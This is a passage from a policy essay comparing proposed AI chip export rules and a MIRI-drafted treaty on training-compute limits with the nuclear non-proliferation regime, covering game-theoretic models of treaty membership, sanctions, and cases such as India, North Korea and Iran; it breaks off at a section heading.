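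Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis saw a document describing the conditions. Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a license unless the seller monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that kept them from being linked into a larger cluster. Companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government, and those wanting up to 200,000 might have to accept visits from American officials. For anything bigger, the buyer's country might have to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees.

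The Commerce Department said it wanted to formalize the approach it had used with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Those two countries reportedly had to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent at home, a requirement that would roughly double the cost of a project if applied elsewhere (Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*). Saif Khan, a former Biden official at the Institute for Progress, thought the plan could help prevent chip diversion but worried that the administration cared more about leverage over allies than about security. Washington had just loosened its policy on selling H200s to China itself, which gave his concern some support.

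The Commerce Department sent the plan to other agencies in late February and withdrew it on March 13 without giving a reason (Freifeld, 2026, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*). A former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreement within the administration. Another official told Bloomberg that the discussions had only been preliminary (*US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

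Two administrations with very different views of allies had tried worldwide licensing, but neither had put it into practice. A narrower worldwide rule did take effect in November 2026. It requires sellers to get a license for chips going to a data center in any country, including Germany or Japan, if they know the data center supplies Chinese firms with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 760 H100s. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that sellers must keep records of how the data center checks its customers and must treat a refusal to provide that information as a warning sign.

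Every seller therefore has to ask about Chinese customers, but a hospital in Poland that has none can buy chips as before. This burdens allies much less than either worldwide plan would have. It also relies more on private companies, because sellers and data centers have to find out who the customers are. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, officials would have examined most large orders outside the top tier or approved the buyers in advance.

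### A limit that would bind everyone

None of these rules would have limited what an American company could build in the United States. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects human extinction if companies use anything like current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. If the institute is right, it matters little which country builds superintelligence first.

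They argue for including every country because a smaller agreement would not leave enough time to solve the safety problems, which they think could take decades. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

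The six-month figure fits most estimates of the Chinese lag in 2026, which range from four to nine months. But it is the time needed to reach today's frontier, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. Distillation from American models also helps Chinese labs catch up, but it would help less once they were in front. The figure of a couple of years is even less certain, because developers in other countries would need a lot of chips. If Washington and Beijing both refused to supply them, catching up could take much longer.

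The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The limit is strict, at a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times as much computation as the draft would allow. Existing models could stay in use, but developers could use no more than 10^23 operations to train them further.

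To make evasion difficult, the draft would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored site. The number follows from the training limits:

training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of full speed achieved)

An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on eight-bit numbers. Sixteen of them running at half speed would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Somebody with a small private cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily but could not practically break the ban.

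Better methods would gradually make these limits useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years, and a run of about 1.2 × 10^22 operations could produce what takes 10^24 today. The draft would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. This ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of this research. The draft relies on interviews with researchers, auditors in high-risk organizations, and protection for whistleblowers.

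An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the system. It would decide by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body beneath it. A French university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would normally need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors standing in its data center. Every country would face the same training limits, but the United States and China would have more power over how they were administered.

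### Why a universal treaty would still single out countries

The draft treats countries that refuse to join much as the United States has treated China. Members could not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders without special permission, which the treaty's technical body would normally refuse. They would also need authorization to sell outsiders many ordinary chips, such as those in modern phones. If these controls failed, members could impose sanctions and eventually take stronger action to disrupt a dangerous project.

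So even a plan built on equal obligation needs targeted restrictions, and it would face the problems those restrictions already have. An outsider could try to buy chips through a member country. It could also rent computing power there. The draft would permit this under monitoring, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban it too.

The treaty would change the condition for getting chips. Under American rules, a Chinese company faces restrictions because it is Chinese, and nothing it does will change that. Under the treaty, any country could end the restrictions by joining and accepting the limits. This would give the target a reason to cooperate, which a policy of keeping China as far behind as possible does not provide. Members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval. Chipmaking equipment would be harder to get, even for members, because the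 drafters worry that a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

### Whether governments could negotiate and enforce it

The treaty would require large sacrifices from its members. The United States would give up its lead, other countries would lose the chance to build their own advanced models, and everyone would forgo the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues reply that existing AI services could continue, that companies would still own their chips, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the sacrifice. This last argument depends heavily on the estimated risk, and a government that put the chance at one in a million would find the sacrifice absurd.

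Negotiation would also be slow. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union took nine years of intermittent talks, while the American lead in AI is less than a year. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding obligations later. They also argue that delay makes the task harder, because chips spread and secret facilities become more likely. That is a good reason to start early, but the talks would still be slow.

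Another difficulty is that companies would have to show inspectors their training code and data, and armies and intelligence agencies would have to let them check sensitive data centers. The drafters point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, and that the United States stations two government inspectors at each of its commercial nuclear power plants. They would allow more automated checks and less foreign access at sensitive sites, but admit that other members might see this as unfair. Chips that report reliably on their own use could eventually replace many of the visits, but the drafters think these are probably two to five years away.

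Governments might also fail to enforce the limits at home. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province with a successful AI company would have similar reasons to ignore violations. To supplement national regulators, the draft would place inspectors at declared sites, let whistleblowers claim asylum abroad, and have the United States and China each use their own intelligence services to look for violations.

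That answer is weakest for undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find data centers with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. On their assumptions about speed, 1,000 hidden H100s could pass the 10^24 limit in under two weeks. One such run would probably not be a disaster, since the drafters set the limit well below the level they consider dangerous, but a country that could repeat it would be hard to trust. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the consent of the whole executive council, so China and the United States could each block one on their own territory.

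## The case for a common rule with separate bargains: the nuclear regime

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) covers nearly every country but does not treat them all equally. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire any. The governments behind it also offered protection or money to some countries that hesitated, threatened others, and restricted nuclear sales to countries that stayed out. A similar agreement on AI chips would fall between a ban on one country and an equal limit for everyone.

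### How an unequal treaty gained members

The treaty opened for signature in 1968. It recognizes as nuclear powers the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament. France and China did not join until 1992, even though the treaty favored them.

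Many countries gave up very little by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) gives the examples of Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco, which were at peace with their neighbors and mainly wanted American fuel for research reactors. Sweden had more to lose, because it could have built a bomb fairly quickly. Its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States in 1963 that Sweden had no desire to build one but that the decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired one. A treaty that bound West Germany was therefore valuable to Sweden, even though it let the five nuclear powers keep their weapons.

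Other countries wanted more than the treaty offered. In the 1970s, South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium for bombs. The United States blocked the sale by threatening to stop deliveries to a reactor under construction in South Korea and promising to keep American troops in the country. After the Soviet Union broke up, American mediation and money helped persuade Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to join the treaty as countries without nuclear weapons.

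At first, a country could stay outside the treaty and still import reactors and fuel, as long as it let inspectors check the facilities that used them. In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and drawing up a list of goods to control. But the members soon disagreed, and the group did not meet for thirteen years. The United States, Canada and Australia held most of the uranium and wanted tight rules, while France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to sell plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

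The 1991 Gulf War brought the suppliers back together by exposing an Iraqi weapons program that had employed 7,000 people and stayed hidden from inspectors for nearly a decade. In 1992 the group agreed to require full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all of a country's nuclear material, not only imported items. A country outside the treaty could no longer buy a reactor by letting inspectors into that reactor alone while it built bombs elsewhere.

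### Why the founders made different offers to different countries

Verdier uses a mathematical model to explain why a treaty, private deals and punishment might work better together than any of them alone. The model starts with two rival neighbors, each deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Each country's stake in the weapon, *z*, is the influence it gains if it alone is armed, and also what it loses if only its rival is. The cost of building the weapon is *c*. One country's payoffs are:

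| | Rival arms | Rival does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| Country arms | −c | z − c |
| Country does not arm | −z | 0 |

If the stake is larger than the cost, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by arming, no matter what its rival does, but when both arm, both bear the cost *c* and neither gains an advantage, so they would have been better off if neither had armed.

The treaty's founders can change the choice by offering a payment, *a*, to a country that gives up the weapon and threatening a penalty, *d*, if it refuses to sign. The payment can be technology, aid or a promise of military protection. If the rival arms, signing is worth a − z and refusing is worth −c − d. If the rival does not arm, signing is worth *a* and refusing is worth z − c − d. Both comparisons give the same condition for signing:

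a ≥ z − c − d

Suppose that the cost and the penalty are both 1 and that three countries have stakes of 2, 5 and 12. They need payments of 0, 3 and 10. The founders then have several options:

| Approach | Total payments | Negotiations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same offer to all three | 30 | 1 | All three sign |
| A separate offer to each | 13 | 3 | All three sign |
| Separate offers only to the countries with stakes of 2 and 5 | 3 | 2 | The country with a stake of 12 stays out and the founders pay to punish it |

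A single offer has to satisfy the country that is hardest to persuade, so the founders overpay the other two by a total of 17. Separate offers avoid the overpayment but require more negotiations. In this example, the single offer is cheaper only if each negotiation costs more than 8.5.

Leaving out the country with the largest stake saves the founders a payment of 10 and one negotiation, but they must then bear the cost of punishing it and live with the danger of its weapons. They will do so only if buying its signature would cost even more. Verdier shows that when negotiation costs are moderate, the best plan is a treaty for countries with small stakes, the treaty plus private deals for those with medium stakes, and punishment for those with the largest.

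Signing is not the same as complying, so the model also includes a penalty for members that cheat, *s*. If inspectors fail to catch a cheater with probability *q*, and the founders pay a country only just enough to sign, the penalty must be at least:

s = (z − c) × q ÷ (1 − q) + d

For the country with a stake of 5, the penalty must be 5 if inspectors miss half of all cheating, and 37 if they miss nine-tenths of it. Under the formula, if outsiders are treated more harshly (a higher *d*), the penalty for cheating must also rise, because the pressure pushes countries that would have preferred to keep the weapon into joining the treaty. Washington could face the same problem with chips if it threatened reluctant governments into adopting its export rules, since some might then enforce them badly.

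The model leaves out some of the hardest problems. Verdier treats the founders as a single player and assumes that everybody knows each country's stake and that countries believe the founders' promises and threats. The model can therefore show which offer would work if countries believed it, but not how the founders could make it credible.

### Which countries joined, and when

To test the model, Verdier looked at how quickly countries ratified the treaty. The main analysis covers 157 countries, 151 of which ratified, and leaves out the five recognized nuclear powers. It estimates how much each characteristic of a country raises or lowers its chance of ratifying at any given time, holding the others constant.

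| Characteristic | Change in the rate of joining |
|---|---|
| Long-running rivalry with another country | −41% |
| Defense guarantee from the United States or the Soviet Union | +71% |
| Membership of the Rio Pact, a defense treaty between the United States and Latin American countries | −57% |
| Income per person one standard deviation above average | −35% |
| Population one standard deviation above average | −23% |

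These results mostly fit the model. Countries with rivals have more to gain from the weapon, and rich or large countries can afford it more easily, so both should be harder to persuade. A superpower's guarantee compensates a country for going without the weapon. American aid had much less effect, with a large increase in aid raising the rate by only about 4 percent.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. In Verdier's first version, neither rivalry nor guarantees had a statistically significant effect. They became significant only after Verdier added a separate variable for the Rio Pact countries, and the only explanation given for their different behavior is their "love-hate relation" with the United States. Choosing a variable after seeing the first results makes it easier to find a pattern that is partly luck. Many of the guarantees also came from alliances such as NATO, whose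 members may have signed because of general American influence rather than in exchange for protection.

Verdier also found that countries joined at about half the usual rate from 1977 to 1991, when the suppliers were divided. During those years Argentina and Brazil began weapons programs outside the treaty, South Africa built a bomb, and four members (Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea) began to cheat. After the suppliers began cooperating again, Argentina, Brazil and others joined. The timing suggests that supplier coverage matters a great deal, but the data cannot separate its effect from that of the Cold War's end, which came in the same period, or from South Africa's own political reasons for disarming.

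### Why the superpowers had to cooperate

The nuclear regime was founded by two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, which agreed on little else, though the model treats them as a single founder. If Washington had cut off supplies to a country that wanted the bomb, Moscow could have offered it reactors and gained an ally. In a 2015 article, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman examined how the superpowers avoided this.

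Scholars had usually described the nuclear regime either as a cartel that the nuclear powers imposed on everyone else or as a grand bargain that benefited both sides. Coe and Vaynman argue that it had to be both. A few countries would not give up the bomb voluntarily, so the superpowers had to work together to coerce them. But coercion takes substantial resources, and the superpowers could sustain it only because most countries complied without it.

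The superpowers had not always wanted to cooperate. Until well into the 1960s, each saw advantages in letting some of its allies have nuclear weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, the superpowers changed their minds after France and China got the bomb and became more difficult allies. Coe and Vaynman examined historical documents and a dataset of superpower responses to countries that refused to join the treaty or broke it. They found that the responses fitted their theory, and concluded that the regime had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. Several earlier studies had found little or no effect.

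In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts this account of the motives. He thinks Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, and that the superpowers wanted to calm their rivalry in Europe once each could destroy the other. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said at the time that the treaty was aimed at West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticize it, partly because India could help balance China.

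The United States made similar exceptions. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help to resist them. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, later said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear program but "we will now set that aside for the time being". Washington kept giving Pakistan full military aid until 1990, by which time Pakistan was close to having a bomb.

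Nuti's examples do not disprove the theory, since the superpowers did cooperate against many other countries. But the examples show that both superpowers gave up enforcement when a more urgent interest conflicted with it. This is a problem for any regime that depends on powerful countries to punish their friends.

### What sanctions can and cannot do

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that US sanctions have discouraged countries from starting nuclear weapons programs since the late 1970s. The United States began to use sanctions regularly then, after Congress had passed laws that made the threat credible. Sanctions have failed to halt programs that were already under way, but Miller argues that this record is misleading because it leaves out the countries that were deterred from starting.

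The effect is easy to miss because nobody imposes sanctions on a country that the threat has already deterred. If fear of sanctions stopped fifteen of twenty governments that were considering a bomb, and the other five carried on despite being sanctioned, anyone who studied only those five would conclude that sanctions never work. In practice, it is hard to establish how many governments the threat deterred, because some would have lost interest anyway. Miller's conclusion therefore depends on comparing what happened before and after the threat became credible.

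This suggests a restriction works best if the target finds it credible before investing heavily in an alternative. It may be too late to deter China from developing its own AI chips, since it has already invested billions of dollars in its chip industry. Sanctions might still discourage other countries from helping China or from building chip industries outside the rules.

Countries must also believe they will get the promised rewards. Bell and colleagues (2023) attribute the success of American nonproliferation policy partly to the country's economic and military power and partly to agreement between its political parties, which made its promises more believable. That agreement has weakened. In 2018, President Trump left his predecessor's nuclear deal with Iran, and a reviewer for the academic forum H-Diplo/ISSF says this shows how tempting it is to abandon the other party's commitments.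 Miller (2019) recommends making the rewards quicker and more useful, for example with government export credits and clear advice to companies about which business is legal once sanctions end. He also suggests lifting some sanctions imposed for other reasons, to give countries a worthwhile reward for limiting their nuclear programs.

### India, Pakistan and North Korea

India has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its main objection was that five countries could keep their nuclear weapons indefinitely while everyone else was barred from having any. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, then a senior adviser to the prime minister, called this "nuclear apartheid". India's condition for signing was that the nuclear powers disarm.

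The nuclear powers were unwilling to disarm to satisfy India. Verdier points out that countries such as Japan had given up the bomb partly because American nuclear weapons protected them, and that some of these countries might have wanted their own bombs if Washington had disarmed. India thus resembled the country with a stake of 12 in the example above, and the suppliers mostly excluded it for three decades.

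In 2005, President George W. Bush agreed to resume civilian nuclear trade with India, which his administration saw as an increasingly important partner. In September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement for full-scope safeguards. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, open the civilian ones to inspectors, and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing.

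The exemption brought more Indian reactors under inspection, but it also showed that a large and useful country could outlast the punishment. Pakistan wanted the same exemption and did not get it, but China kept selling it reactors, saying it had agreed to the sales before it joined the suppliers' group in 2004. No country has left the treaty since 2008, so the direct damage seems to have been limited. But it is now harder to tell other governments that the full-scope rule applies to everyone.

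Pakistan posed a different problem because it went from buying forbidden technology to selling it. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company that had access to designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He took the designs home, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European firms. Khan's network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

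In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A company in Malaysia had made the parts, and they had passed through Dubai. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's members had been able to control their own exports but had missed a workshop in a country that nobody thought of as a nuclear supplier. A supplier regime therefore needs to add new supplier countries as the technology spreads, and it works better if transit countries also participate.

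North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, when it had Soviet protection. According to Verdier, that protection lost credibility in the late 1980s and Russia formally withdrew it in 1991, which prompted North Korea to speed up its nuclear program. In the model's terms, North Korea had lost what it received in return for membership. It announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb three years later.

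Sanctions have not reversed this. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that North Korea has assembled about 60 warheads and has enough material for at least 30 more (Croucher, 2026, *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea’s Little Rocket Man*). Experts cited in NDTV's *Kim Jong Un Makes Rare Show Of Nuclear Warheads After Snubbing Trump* think it can now produce material for 12 to 15 bombs a year, up from about six during Trump's first term. Kim Jong Un said the country would never change its status as a nuclear power.

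North Korea is the only country to have left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It was harder to punish because it is very isolated, and the nuclear regime has restrained many countries that had more to lose. But any member can withdraw on three months' notice, so a government can learn a good deal about nuclear technology as a member and then leave.

### Iran and the 2026 review conference

Iran is a harder test because it is still a member. Western governments accuse it of hiding nuclear work from inspectors for more than two decades. In June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement, and Israel and the United States bombed three of its nuclear facilities that month. They attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. In early December, the United States was still enforcing a naval blockade, according to Global Times' *Iran to take action if US refrains from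 ending blockade, accepting conditions* (2026).

Since February, inspectors have done on-site checks only at the Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said in a statement that inspectors lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium about 18 months ago, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The IAEA estimates the stock at about 972 pounds, enriched to up to 60 percent, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Bombs normally use uranium enriched to about 90 percent, which is a fairly short step from 60 percent.

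Iran told the IAEA in November that it would not discuss resuming inspections while President Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Russia and China supported Iran, saying in a joint statement with it that full inspections depended on an end to the attacks and credible guarantees against new ones. The IAEA's board had reported Iran to the United Nations Security Council in September, but Russia and China can veto any penalty there. In her 2017 review of Coe and Vaynman's article, Macdonald asked whether China would be as willing to help enforce the regime as the Soviet Union had been, and in Iran's case it has not been.

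Some Iranian politicians want to leave the treaty. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) reports that the Paydari Front, a hardline faction, called for withdrawal in October. The faction objected to the division between nuclear haves and have-nots and argued that the recent wars showed Iran needed a deterrent. Members of parliament were still debating the idea in mid-November, according to *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (Euronews, 2026). Iran's foreign minister said on November 1 that the country remained a member and kept its commitments.

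The attacks damaged Iran's facilities, but they probably also increased its stake in having a bomb. In Verdier's model, a bigger stake means the founders must offer more or threaten worse to keep a country in the regime. Military force can also end inspections, and then nobody outside the country knows whether it worked.

The dispute over Iran also contributed to the failure of the treaty's 2026 review conference. Members meet about every five years to assess the treaty and agree on next steps. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that this conference ended on May 22 without agreement, after four weeks of talks in New York. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), it was the first time three review conferences in a row had failed.

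The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said the final draft's language on Iran was "a very important reason" for the failure. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, explain that the United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn the attacks on its facilities. A paragraph on North Korea's weapons had already been cut, apparently because Russia objected.

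Disarmament caused nearly as much resentment. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons, even as the United States, Russia and China criticized one another's arsenals. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the nuclear powers' refusal to talk seriously about disarmament. The nuclear powers still cooperate to protect their privileges, but less to enforce the rules on others.

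Despite the failure, the treaty still binds its 191 members, who plan to hold the next review conference in 2031. Elbahtimy thinks they came remarkably close to agreement this time. The arms race among the three largest nuclear powers may be a greater danger. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, expects it to give many other countries a reason to arm. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers that if they ignored their own promises, they could not expect other countries to keep theirs.

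The regime has probably done well on denial. More than thirty countries have explored getting nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The regime has done worse on assurance, especially for countries that fear an attack or doubt that the nuclear powers will ever disarm. Its durability has depended on most members having little reason to leave.

### A similar agreement for AI chips

Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, proposed such an agreement in his 2025 paper *Domestic Frontier AI Regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-Led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI*. His Secure Chips Agreement would make a country's access to advanced chips depend on how it regulates the most powerful AI models.

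Governments would first set their own rules for training runs above a certain amount of computing power. They might require risk assessments, official approval before training and reports on how data centers use their chips. A new International AI Agency, modeled on the IAEA, would monitor these national systems and certify those that met a common standard. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips.

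Belfield's plan is much less strict than the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, which would ban large training runs everywhere. Belfield's plan would let companies continue to build more powerful models if their governments regulated them properly. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could train the most advanced models in a joint public-private project. That would resemble the NPT's division between countries that have the most powerful technology and countries that use the peaceful benefits.

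Like Scher and colleagues' treaty, Belfield's agreement would let China qualify for chips. Belfield's condition is that China regulate its AI labs and let outsiders check. The same condition might apply to the United States, which imports many of its chips from Taiwan. If American officials could make the certifying agency refuse China for political reasons, Beijing would see little difference from the present rules.

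The offer would be attractive to most countries because they have no realistic chance of making their own advanced chips or training the most powerful models. They would give up little and gain a reliable supply. Washington could make separate deals with the harder cases, as it already has with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

China would be the hardest country to persuade, even setting aside how chips differ from uranium. Verdier's formula roughly shows why. Let *z* be China's stake in developing AI without outside limits, *c* the cost of building its own chip supply, and *d* the harm it suffers from losing foreign chips. If *z* is 12 and *c* and *d* are both 4, an offer worth 4 would be enough. If better Chinese factories reduced *c* and *d* to 1 each, the offer would have to be worth 10. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a smaller offer would probably be enough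 while China still depends on foreign chips.

The United States and the other main suppliers could start without China, since Huawei does not yet make enough chips to export many. They would need China's cooperation once Huawei did, because it could then supply any country the agency had refused to certify.

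## Where the nuclear precedent does not carry over to AI

Belfield's plan relies on suppliers being able to withhold advanced chips, as they could withhold uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), the defense researchers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get without them. They argue that AI has no such ingredient, because other countries can learn to make chips, better methods reduce the number needed, and anyone can copy a finished model.

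AI differs from nuclear technology in important ways, as Horowitz and Kahn argue, but some of these differences make a leaky restriction more useful for AI than for nuclear weapons.

### The second superpower is the target

The United States and the Soviet Union usually enforced the nuclear rule together. In AI, the United States is trying to restrict the country whose help it would most need to enforce a worldwide rule.

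This breaks an assumption in Verdier's model, which treats the founders as a single player. In the model, a country signs if the payment, *a*, at least equals its stake in the technology minus the cost of building it and the penalty for refusing, or z − c − d. Suppose that a rival power rewards countries for refusing, and call the reward *r*. The condition becomes:

a ≥ z − c − d + r

The country with a stake of 5 faces a cost and a penalty of 1 each, so founders who cooperate can win it over with a payment of 3. If a rival offers the country a reward of 2 and also compensates it for the penalty, so that *d* falls to zero, the payment has to be 6. The rival can then raise its offer, and the founder has to raise the payment to match.

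China has few AI chips to offer other countries for now, but it can offer loans, access to its market and AI models that anyone can download. These offers therefore weaken participation in the restrictions first. If Huawei began exporting chips in large numbers, the restrictions would also cover less of the chip supply.

China's size also makes the nuclear precedent harder to apply. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that nuclear inspections have mostly applied to regional powers, and that the great powers have not accepted anything as intrusive. Smaller countries could rely on a superpower's protection instead of their own weapons, but China has no such protector.

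Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention does not qualify because the major powers that signed it already had nuclear weapons, which were more useful. It also had no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union broke it. An equal obligation on AI would therefore require more of Washington and Beijing than the nuclear treaty required of the superpowers.

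### The same chips have peaceful and military uses

A country can run a nuclear power station without owning a plant that enriches uranium or extracts plutonium, so suppliers could sell the station and withhold the plant. Countries that went without nuclear technology altogether also gave up fairly little, since nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy.

Safe and dangerous uses are harder to separate for AI chips than for nuclear technology. The chips that train a model to read X-rays can also train one to find flaws in software, and a single model may do both. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore ask whether countries could benefit from AI without receiving the technology or its riskiest inputs. They think a regime restricting chips would be difficult or impossible to build if ordinary businesses need the same chips as the most advanced AI.

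One partial solution for countries denied chips is to sell them access to models through an application programming interface (API). The customer sends requests to a model on the developer's computers and receives answers, but never the weights. This is a bit like selling a country electricity instead of a reactor. It makes going without chips easier, but it leaves the customer dependent on a foreign company and that company's government. Destination coverage therefore burdens uninvolved countries more than nuclear controls did, which makes them less likely to participate.

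Horowitz and Kahn also point out that even a crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They see this as another reason to abandon the nuclear framework, but it also means that partial denial can be worthwhile. A chip rule that cut China's supply by half could still slow its labs considerably, whereas a nuclear rule that let through enough plutonium for several bombs would have failed. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might change this by giving its first developer a lasting advantage. A small leak could then matter as much as a small leak of plutonium.

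### Copied weights and rented chips leave nothing missing

Nuclear inspectors compare a country's records with the material on site and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work. Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so counting would not reveal the theft. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that a thief might need to compromise only one device to get a powerful model out of a monitored system.

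Remote access causes a similar problem for chip counts, since a rented chip never leaves its declared site. Restrictions on destinations must therefore cover customers as well as shipments. Tang and Tran describe this as a shift toward managing how companies accumulate and use computing power over time.

Large training runs leave physical traces because they use a lot of electricity and produce a lot of heat. But power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware. Software that also analyzes network traffic and chip activity has identified training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a user who is trying to fool it.

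A developer could also hide a large training run by splitting it into smaller ones. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations. According to an analysis that Ansari cites, its developer could in theory have hidden this as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty starts to require approval. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. In one project, the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

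It is unclear whether methods for splitting up a training run can keep up with the most advanced models. These methods are a bigger problem for a cap that binds every country equally than for a restriction aimed at China, because inspectors enforcing a worldwide cap have to find every secret run, while splitting up a run does not give a Chinese lab any more chips.

### Private companies sell AI to the public

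Governments ran the nuclear weapons programs and specialists handle nuclear material, whereas private companies are developing the most advanced AI and selling it to ordinary people. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as an advantage because governments can fine companies and take them to court much more easily than they can other governments. They add that the advantage may not last if governments take over the most powerful projects.

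Companies can also lobby against the rules. In 2025, Nvidia helped persuade Congress to drop a measure that would have given American customers priority for AI chips. The measure's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Nuclear exporters also resisted controls in the 1970s, but the market for AI chips is much larger, so restrictions on them face stronger commercial pressure, which mainly affects how long the restrictions last.

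### The important amount of computing power keeps changing

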